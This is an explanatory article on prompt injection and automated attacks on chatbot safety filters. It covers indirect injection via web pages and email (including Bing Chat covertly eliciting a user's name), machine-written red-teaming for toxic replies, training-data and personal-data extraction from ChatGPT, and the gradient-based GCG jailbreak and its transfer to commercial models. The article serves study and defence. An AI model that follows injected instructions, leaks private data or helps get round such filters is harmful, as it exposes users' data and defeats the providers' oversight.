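# Automated prompt injection against filters for private data and toxic content

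## Prompt injection, safety filters and what automation changes

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. LLMs, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and continue or answer the text they receive. Companies now connect them to email, documents, web search and payment tools. An attacker who controls a model may therefore reach private data, meaning personal or confidential information that the model memorised in training or can access while it works. Prompt injection can also make a chatbot produce toxic content, which is abusive, hateful, sexual or otherwise harmful output that its provider forbids. Providers try to stop both with safety filters, which are separate checks on what enters or leaves a model. Since 2022, researchers and attackers have increasingly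 used software to write, test and improve injection text, and at that volume even a filter with a small error rate can let many attacks through.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection came to light in applications built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The software developer Willison (2022) named the attack that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, but later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term on 13 May. Willison's post was prompted by an example of a translation service that pasted each customer's text after a fixed sentence asking for a French translation. Riley Goodside, who published the example, put an instruction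 in the customer's text, and GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating it. GPT-3 still did so after Goodside added a long warning to the fixed sentence that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on then-current architectures.

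The difficulty comes from how a model processes text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. The developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's request and any email or web page the software has retrieved form one sequence, from which the model computes a likely next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this process has no equivalent of a database's division between commands and data, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed. Developers put tags around each part of the sequence to record its source, and they train models to give the system message more authority than a web page. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training makes a model more likely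 to follow them without guaranteeing that it will.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the first step of the computation. A conventional model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's command as in a stranger's email. The later layers have to distinguish the two from context. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair 90 degrees. The researchers fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. Averaged across the models, attack success on one standard test of injections hidden in text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder test it fell only from 45% to 36%. The method also requires software that can identify in advance which text is data,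 which is possible in an email program but often not in a general chat assistant.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what a model uses in place of a reliable boundary between sources of text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different source tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Since only the tag varied, the probes could not learn to rely on style or subject. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the category that covers retrieved web pages. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. In these tests, style affected the model's internal picture of a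 text's source more than the label did. This is a problem for security because attackers control the style of the text they insert, even though the provider controls the labels. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the person using the model types in the attacker's text. An early case came within days of the September 2022 post, when a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Willison recounts that Twitter users soon got the bot to leak its confidential instructions and to post toxic content in the form of a threat to overthrow the president.

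In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the attacker is then a third party and the user is often the victim, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People often use the word interchangeably with "prompt injection", which Willison (2024) complained about in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, quotes his definition, under which an injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. An attack on the model's safeguards without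 that joining is only a jailbreak. Willison also objected that an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy wrongly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks and direct injections together under the heading "direct prompting attacks".

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap, since a hidden instruction in a web page may also ask for forbidden content. The distinction still matters for filtering because the harm in a jailbreak is the output itself, so a successful one usually leaves evidence there. A successful injection may instead produce a polite email with a customer list attached, which is harmful only because it goes to the wrong recipient.

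Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect injection and gave the first systematic account of it. They built mock applications on OpenAI models, with simulated tools for search, for reading and sending email, for looking up contacts in an address book and for storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, by placing instructions in invisible parts of web pages and opening those pages in a browser whose chatbot sidebar could read them. They stored the pages on their own computers so that no member of the public would come across the instructions.

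In one Bing Chat test, the planted text instructed the model to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how to persuade the user. The chatbot began with small talk about plans for the next day, learned that the user (one of the researchers) was a journalist, and later offered a link containing the name. In the mock email application, an injected message made the assistant forward that same message to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. In another test, the injection survived a reset because the assistant had saved part of it in its notes.

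Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but that the same kind of text worked when it arrived through a web page. An output filter deleted some clearly forbidden answers halfway through, but the chatbot kept following the injected instructions in its next replies. The researchers demonstrated these attacks without measuring how often they succeeded, though they reported that the first draft of an attack text often worked, even with spelling mistakes. Injections aimed at the programming assistant GitHub Copilot were much less reliable and lost most of their effect inside larger programs.

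### One request through a protected system

Suppose an employee asks a company's email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from an outsider, contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Moving data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration, and a well-protected system has four safeguards against it.

An input filter checks text before it reaches the model. The employee's own sentence is harmless and passes. Whether anything checks the emails depends on the design, and in 2023 Bing Chat apparently didn't check the pages it retrieved. Extending the filter to retrieved text only partly closes that gap. A list of banned phrases fails because, as David C puts it, there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. A second language model can judge meaning instead of matching phrases, but it also reads the attacker's text. Willison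 reproduced an example from 2022 in which the suspect text included a line addressed to the detector, and the detector reported that no injection had occurred. NIST warns that the failures of such detectors may be correlated with those of the models they monitor, so a text that defeats one is more likely than usual to defeat the other.

The combined text then reaches the model, which refusal training has taught to decline certain requests. This training suits requests that are plainly harmful, such as a demand for racial abuse. It is less suited to stopping the model from sending a customer list, because a good email assistant should send one when its owner asks. Ye and colleagues note that a model that learns to distrust every upload must also distrust the uploads its user wants.

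An output filter checks the reply, and ideally also the action the model proposes to take. It may recognise a list of names and addresses, but only if it covers the route by which the data would leave, a condition that is easy to miss. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) documents data leaving commercial products through links, tool calls and images. When a chat window loads an image from an outside server, it sends that server a web address that can contain private data, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

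The remaining safeguard is limits on tools, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. These limits matter most for an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools, for example to read files, send email or make payments. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to send files from the company's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email would not be allowed to send them either, whatever the email contains. NIST likewise advises developers to design systems as if the model will produce malicious output whenever it processes malicious text.

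Of the four defenses, limits on tools protect private data best because they alone don't rely on a statistical judgment about language. However, they prevent the assistant in the example from answering outsiders and attaching files without a person's approval. They also do little against toxic content, since a chatbot can insult a customer without using any tools. To prevent toxic content, a provider depends on refusal training and filters.

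### What the filters look for

A private-data filter usually combines several checks. The simplest is a pattern rule. Payment card numbers usually have 13 to 19 digits, and the last digit is calculated from the others by a public formula, so a filter can find digit strings of the right length and test them. A random string passes the test one time in ten, so some order numbers and tracking codes will look like card numbers. Names, addresses and employers have no fixed pattern, so filters use named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the words that refer to people, places and organisations. These labels don't distinguish public from private information, so a surgeon's name that is public on a hospital website gets the same label as a patient's name, which may be private.

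The third check compares output with secrets the provider already holds, such as passwords, access keys or the system message. For system messages, NIST describes searching the output for a particular word or phrase, or comparing short runs of words in the output with those in the original. Such matching raises few false alarms but can miss a paraphrase. NIST notes that nobody has yet shown these defences to be rigorous.

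Toxic text has no fixed format to match, so a toxicity filter is typically a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the provider blocks everything that scores above a chosen threshold. A stricter filter, with a lower threshold, catches more toxic text but also blocks more text that merely resembles it, such as a villain's dialogue in a novel, a question about sexual health, or a moderator's quote from a reported message.

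Because most traffic is harmless, a stricter filter quickly adds false alarms. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are toxic. At a threshold of 0.9, its filter might catch 70% of the toxic replies and wrongly block 0.1% of the rest, stopping 700 toxic replies and 999 harmless ones. At 0.5, it might catch 95% and wrongly block 2%, stopping 950 toxic replies and 19,980 harmless ones. The stricter setting catches 250 more toxic replies but blocks almost 19,000 more harmless ones, about 76 for each extra catch. Commercial pressure therefore pushes providers away from the strictest settings, and some toxic text will always score below the threshold, which is the text an attacker tries to find.

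### Automation and repeated attempts

Software can take over that search in three main ways. In template filling, a program inserts many requests into wordings a person has prepared. In search, a program repeatedly changes a wording and keeps the changes that bring it closer to success, sometimes using the model's gradients. Developers can also train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.

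An attacker model writes attacks, which are tried on a target model. A white-box attack uses access to the target's internals, while a black-box attack relies only on sending inputs and reading outputs. NIST describes a common black-box setup that adds a judge to decide whether each output counts as a success. Once the setup is running, no person needs to revise the attempts. Defenders use the same methods to find and repair a system's weaknesses, which is called automated red teaming.

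The usual measure of results is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. ASR@10 is the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The two can differ widely. If 25 of 500 attempts succeed across 50 test cases, with ten attempts at each, the ASR is 5%. ASR@10 is 50% if those successes fall in 25 different cases, but only 6% if they all fall in three. Any reported rate also depends on how success is judged. Testers can verify that a file arrived at an outside server, but they often rely on another model to judge whether a reply was toxic, and that model makes errors.

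A filter that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail at least once over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a filter that stops 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.01, and the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 299.

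| Share of attempts the filter stops | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a filter is improved so that it lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get past it. This was a serious obstacle when a person had to write each attempt, but with automation it may only mean running a program for longer and paying more for computing.

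Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when the same inputs fail every time. If one request in a hundred always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but repeating a blocked request a thousand times achieves nothing. Randomness in the model's replies makes repetition somewhat useful, but some systems have little of it. Greshake and colleagues switched it off in their mock applications to make their results reproducible. Attempts may also largely succeed or fail together when an attacker sends one text to a million people who all use the same assistant with the same filter.

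The formula understates the danger when the attacker can learn which attempts work better. Ye and colleagues placed a fixed command to send away a secret file inside 212 different templates, hid the results in random web pages and had an agent summarise the pages. They sorted 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probes registered the command as the user's own words. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. If attempts within each group were independent, an attacker would need 35 attempts from the lowest group for an even chance of at least one success, but two from the highest group would give a 91% chance. Attackers without access to the model's internals cannot run the probes, but they can count successes and drop the wordings that fail. An attack designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack.

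Safeguards can also fail together. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If they were trained on similar examples and miss the same attacks, as many as one in 100 could get past both.

Defenders can respond while an attacker is still making attempts. NIST lists query limits and bans for users who appear malicious, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. These measures depend on the defender being able to observe the failures. An attacker may instead practise on a downloaded model and send the real target only the finished text. If attacks developed on one model often succeed on another, which is called transfer, query limits and bans offer little protection.

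## Machine-written tests for toxic replies and leaked training data, 2022 to 2023

Query limits and bans restrict outsiders, but a company testing its own model can send it as many inputs as its computers can handle. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this advantage to look for toxic replies and leaked training data in one of its own chatbots. The paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Testers at the time mostly wrote their questions by hand, which was expensive and limited the range of failures they could find.

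### Half a million questions

The experiment used three models from the Gopher family. An attacker model wrote questions, and the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answered them. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots, then marked each reply as offensive or not. The target's good behaviour depended on a hand-written text placed before each conversation, not on refusal training. The results therefore indicate how much toxic text a filter would have had to catch, but they provide little evidence of how well any filter would have performed.

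Perez and colleagues compared four ways of writing questions. In the simplest, zero-shot generation, the attacker model continued a list of questions from a one-line opening. It produced half a million different questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew offensive replies. In few-shot generation, they showed the attacker model some of these questions as examples, favouring those with the most offensive replies. In supervised learning, they trained it further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for new questions according to the classifier's score for each reply.

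All these figures depend on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the attacker model gets the same reward for eliciting a harmless reply that is wrongly flagged as for eliciting an offensive one.

### Variety against success

The researchers measured variety by how much each question's wording overlapped with that of other questions generated by the same method. Few-shot generation drew more offensive replies than zero-shot generation, with about the same variety. Supervised learning was about as successful as few-shot generation, but its questions were more alike. The most successful version of reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often replied offensively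 when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the attacker model learned to generate that question repeatedly.

This repetition occurs because the thousandth variation on a successful question earns the same reward as the first, while a new kind of question may earn none. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less often successful. An attacker may need only one reliable question, but a developer who fixes the chatbot's answer to it still knows nothing about the chatbot's other weaknesses. A high success rate can therefore be a poor measure of how much a test has found.

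With a moderate penalty, the machine-written questions were about as varied and successful as those from paid human adversaries. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Every method produced some inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies, and an input filter looking for abusive wording would let those questions through. The attacker model also found failures that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 didn't occur in the human-written test conversations.

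Perez and colleagues also had the attacker model hold whole conversations with the chatbot. Offensive replies tended to become more common as these conversations went on, and the more of them the chatbot had already given, the more likely it was to give another. This is a reason to end a conversation after an offensive reply rather than only delete the reply as Bing Chat's output filter did in 2023.

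OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write a large and varied set of goals, each with its own test of success, and then trained an attacker model to achieve them. A trick that produces one kind of forbidden answer therefore earns the attacker no reward when the goal is a different one.

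The attacker model still settled on a small set of tactics, so the researchers let it make several attempts in a row and rewarded it both for succeeding and for differing in style from its earlier attempts. They reported that the attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and remained highly effective. Separate tests of success also let them automate indirect injection attacks, where the attacker might want almost anything and a single toxicity score is of little use. Later attacker models such as GPT-Red also learned by reinforcement learning.

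### Copied text and contact details

Some of the Gopher chatbot's offensive replies were copied from its training data, including a joke about people with dyslexia that appeared there 546 times. Perez and colleagues checked the replies to their half-million questions and found that 1,709, or about one in 300, contained 13 consecutive words that also occurred in the training data. In 821 of these replies, the copied words occurred only once in the training data, so a model can memorise text it has not seen repeatedly.

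The researchers then had the attacker model write 100,000 questions for each kind of identifying information, including contact details. They used pattern-matching rules to find such details in the replies, then checked whether they appeared in the training data.

| Kind of detail | Replies containing one | Different values | Values also in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
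| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

The questions about home addresses produced one address, which was apparently invented. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 looked fake and one may have been real. About 200 of the 479 phone numbers belonged to helplines, government agencies and customer service desks. The chatbot sometimes gave these out in the wrong context, and in one reply it offered a hospital's number as its own. Another 72 numbers occurred only once in the training data, and these included real people's mobile numbers.

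### Training data recovered from ChatGPT

DeepMind could look up Gopher's replies because it had Gopher's training data. Outsiders who attack a commercial chatbot usually cannot tell a memorised phone number from an invented one. In an earlier attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, researchers searched the web by hand and confirmed about 600 memorised passages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated this check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They merged four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and indexed it so that a program could find any passage quickly.

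The researchers counted an output as memorised only if it contained 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, that exactly matched text in the collection. To choose this length, they compared the datasets with news articles written later, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that number to be safe. The rule makes accidental matches very unlikely but misses much of the memorised text. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs, they found memorised text in 150, whereas the automatic check had found it in 70.

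The target was gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI then offered through ChatGPT. When the researchers prompted it with random fragments of web text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from its training data, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without conversational training. They then found a kind of repetitive request that sometimes made the chatbot abandon its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. Much of that text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They automated sending the requests in volume and checking the results, but did not use an attacker model.

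The researchers searched 15,000 of these outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and checked what they found against their collection. They confirmed memorised personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Because the chatbot was under attack, this figure doesn't estimate what an ordinary user would see. The check could confirm only details that were in public datasets, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT had memorised anything confidential. Public details can still do harm when they resurface, for example if the person has had the original page taken down.

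In the attack on ChatGPT, 85.8% of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details contained real ones. In the Gopher experiment, only 17% of the phone numbers and 13% of the email addresses were in the training data. The two studies counted differently, but most of the gap probably arose because a chatbot asked for a phone number can make one up, while the attack on ChatGPT caused it to reproduce whole passages, including the personal details in them.

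In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a peer-reviewed version of the work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) revised the total to 27,171 passages for the same $200. Using pattern rules for a narrower count, they found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs. A toxicity classifier scored 133 outputs above 50%, so an attack aimed at training data could also bring out toxic content.

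### OpenAI's response

Nasr and colleagues noticed the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. They thanked OpenAI for working with them to mitigate it. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reported that, within about a week of publication, ChatGPT was answering such requests with a warning that they might violate its content policy or terms of service. Neowin found no explicit ban in the terms.

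The researchers expected a fix of this kind and doubted that it would be enough. In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they distinguish an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter can easily recognise one odd kind of request, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different request may extract it. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues supported this argument with a second attack. They weakened the chatbot's conversational training using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Afterwards, 24% of outputs from GPT-3.5 and 20% from the newer GPT-4 contained a memorised passage, up from 1% or less.

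Conversational training had also hidden ChatGPT's memorisation from testers who relied on a standard test, in which they give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues correctly. Nasr and colleagues ran this test on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed. ChatGPT continued only 3.5% of them correctly, while the related model without conversational training continued 75%.

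### Why a filter cannot easily recognise a private fact

A pattern rule cannot determine whether a phone number is real or who it belongs to. Applied to the Gopher chatbot, such a rule would have blocked the private mobile numbers, but also about 2,300 numbers that weren't in the training data and about 200 public lines, including suicide helplines. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports the same difficulty with email addresses, because a model asked for one almost always writes something in the right format, whether or not the address exists. Private facts with no fixed format, such as a patient's name, are even harder to distinguish from public ones.

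A filter would need a list of all private facts to recognise every one. Nobody has such a list, because personal details are scattered through trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and whether they are private depends on who published them and why. The list would also be a target for theft. A provider can compare replies with its training data, but a match shows only that the chatbot copied something, which it should do when a user asks for a famous poem or the address of a town hall. Perez and colleagues suggested blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data. This would protect a mobile number that someone posted once, but it would also block a small shop's number.

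Developers can instead try to keep private facts out of the model. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) review the limits of this approach in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. Removing personal details before training works poorly on very large, untidy collections of text. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, comes with a mathematical guarantee but takes a lot of computing power and makes the model less useful. Unlearning, which removes chosen facts after training, may work in only one language. In one study the paper cites, facts deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese.

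Their own experiment, from October 2026, used seven models that anyone can download. They gave each model English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, then translations of the same passages. From the English text, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B correctly produced 329 of 4,695 email addresses and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers. From the Italian, it produced 192 email addresses and 103 phone numbers. A safeguard tested only in English would therefore miss part of the risk. The practical threat is smaller than it looks from these counts, though, because the attacker needs a long stretch of the text just before the detail, and anyone who has that text can probably read the detail too. When the researchers reworded the English passages, the models revealed only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles.

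Recent evidence from deployed chatbots bears less directly on personal data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, despite the safeguards on all four. But a well-known book probably appears in training data far more often than most people's phone numbers do. For personal data, the 2025 figures from Nasr and colleagues appear to be the latest large measurement on a commercial chatbot, and they describe models from 2023 and early 2024.

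Chatbots still give out personal phone numbers without any attack. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months meant for pharmacies and other businesses, after the two chatbots gave out the engineer's number as the businesses' own. Experts were still investigating the cause, which could be memorised text, a faulty web page or an invented number that happened to be real. An output filter would probably not have blocked the reply, since customers expect a chatbot to provide a pharmacy's phone number.

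## Computed text that overrides refusals: the GCG attack of 2023

DeepMind's attacker model learned only from the target's replies. An attacker who can also inspect a model's internal calculations can work out which added words make a particular reply more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this white-box access to compute strings of text that a user could add to the end of a harmful request to make chatbots answer it instead of refusing. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produces jailbreaks in Willison's sense. It attacks refusal training, so a separate output filter could still catch the answer. Before 2023, most jailbreaks were scenarios that people invented, and automatic searches for them had largely failed.

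### An agreeing opening as the objective

An automatic search needs a score to compare strings. Zou and colleagues scored each string by how likely the model was, given that string, to begin its reply with an agreement such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. They left the rest of the reply open because most requests have many possible answers, and a string tuned to produce one particular harmful answer would be of little use for other requests.

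The target reply restates the request after "Sure" to prevent a false success. If the search optimized only for "Sure", it could produce text that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke, because "Sure" is a natural reply to that too.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If *x* is the request plus the added text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the agreeing opening, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

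L = −log *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign means a lower loss is better for the attacker. For example, if an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss is about 1.02. If the model is almost certain to refuse and the opening has a probability of only 0.001, the loss is about 6.91.

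### Why a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue

The opening is harmless in itself, so the attack works only if the model goes on to comply with the request. It usually does, because it computes each token from all the text so far, including its own reply, and in ordinary writing the words "here is" are generally followed by the thing promised.

Refusal training could counteract this tendency by teaching a model to stop partway through an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the training mostly affected the first few words of a reply. They gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. The chat version of Llama 2 began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no refusal training, gave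 harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, that share fell to as little as 2.1%, so a few words could make the base version look almost as safe as the chat version.

The effect also worked in reverse. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening grew longer. They attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't naturally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once gets no practice in recovering from a bad start. Training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more resistant to several attacks, including computed strings. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training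 of current models as shallow in this sense, but cites the 2024 work as its evidence.

### How gradients narrow the search

If the added text has ten tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 320,000 ways to replace a single token, and testing each one means running the model. After choosing the best replacement, the search would have to test another 320,000.

Gradients reduce this work. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would raise or lower the loss, and software with access to the model's internals can compute it for every position at once. Attacks on image classifiers rely mainly on gradients. The gradient predicts quite accurately what happens when a pixel becomes very slightly brighter, and many such changes can produce a picture that looks the same to a person but that the classifier mislabels.

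Replacing one word with another, such as "river" with "seven", is a large jump with no intermediate steps, so the gradient gives only a rough guess of the effect. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them to measure the actual loss. It keeps the best one and repeats the process.

In this invented example, the added text currently gives a loss of 6.91, which means the model has a 0.1% chance of beginning its reply with the agreeing opening. GCG has used the gradient to pick three possible replacements for one word of the added text.

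| Replacement | Loss the gradient predicts | Measured loss | Chance of the agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.08% |
| "seven" | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.50% |
| "copper" | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.15% |

The gradient ranks "river" first, but "river" makes agreement less likely. The search keeps "seven", which makes agreement five times as likely, and continues from there. Each replacement can have a small effect because the gains multiply over many rounds. The finished strings are mostly jumbles of words and punctuation, although Zou and colleagues noticed that some contain fragments that read like instructions to agree.

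A small change to the search made GCG much more effective than an earlier method, AutoPrompt. Both methods use gradients to shortlist replacements, but AutoPrompt picks one position in advance each round, whereas GCG considers every position. With the same objective and the same number of model runs per round, a single GCG string worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to develop it on Llama 2, compared with 36% for an AutoPrompt string.

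The search takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). One data-centre processor was still enough for Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, to generate 1,407 attack prompts for 67 harmful requests in about 50 hours, though they didn't check how many of the prompts worked.

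### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure the attack's success. It contains 500 harmful texts, including profanity, threats, discriminatory remarks and misinformation, and 500 harmful requests on the same themes. An attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the text exactly or, for a request, made a reasonable attempt to comply. People sometimes had to judge whether the model had made such an attempt.

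The researchers attacked two models whose weights anyone could download: the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and Vicuna, a model of the same size that its developers had trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

| Test | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful texts, a new string for each | 88% | 57% |
| Harmful requests, a new string for each | 99% | 56% |
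| 25 harmful requests, one string for all of them | 100% | 88% |
| 100 new harmful requests, the same string | 98% | 84% |

On Llama 2, one string computed for 25 requests succeeded more often than strings computed for individual requests. A likely reason is that a string made for one request can exploit quirks of its wording, while a string that has to work on many must push the model towards agreement in general. The shared string worked on 22 of the 25 requests (88%), which is a small sample, but its 84% success rate on requests not used in the search supports the same conclusion.

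Zou and colleagues called such strings universal. An attacker can run one search and then attach the resulting string to other requests without further computing. Someone with no technical skill can copy it from a website. Reuse also helps defenders, because a provider can recognise a widely shared string by simple matching. But blocking one string does not stop others, and Zou and colleagues point out on their project page that automation makes the supply of new strings virtually unlimited.

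### Transfer to commercial chatbots

GCG requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team was discussing its success against Meta's open chatbot when one member, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT, and the team was surprised that it worked.

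To test the attack systematically, the researchers computed strings on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open models. They attached the strings to 388 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models.

| Target | Request alone | With one string made on both families | With at least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
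| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column, which people usually quote, allow the attacker four tries at each request. The PaLM 2 figures favor the attacker even more. Its replies varied from one run to the next, so the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies was harmful each time. Even so, the computed strings clearly helped. Merely asking the models to begin by agreeing worked on 5.7% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 13.1% with GPT-4, and never with the other three.

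Transfer also depended on how closely the open model used to compute the strings resembled the target. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which Zou and colleagues thought might explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. Beyond a certain point, further optimizing the strings on the open models made them less successful on the commercial ones, presumably because they had become too closely fitted to the open models.

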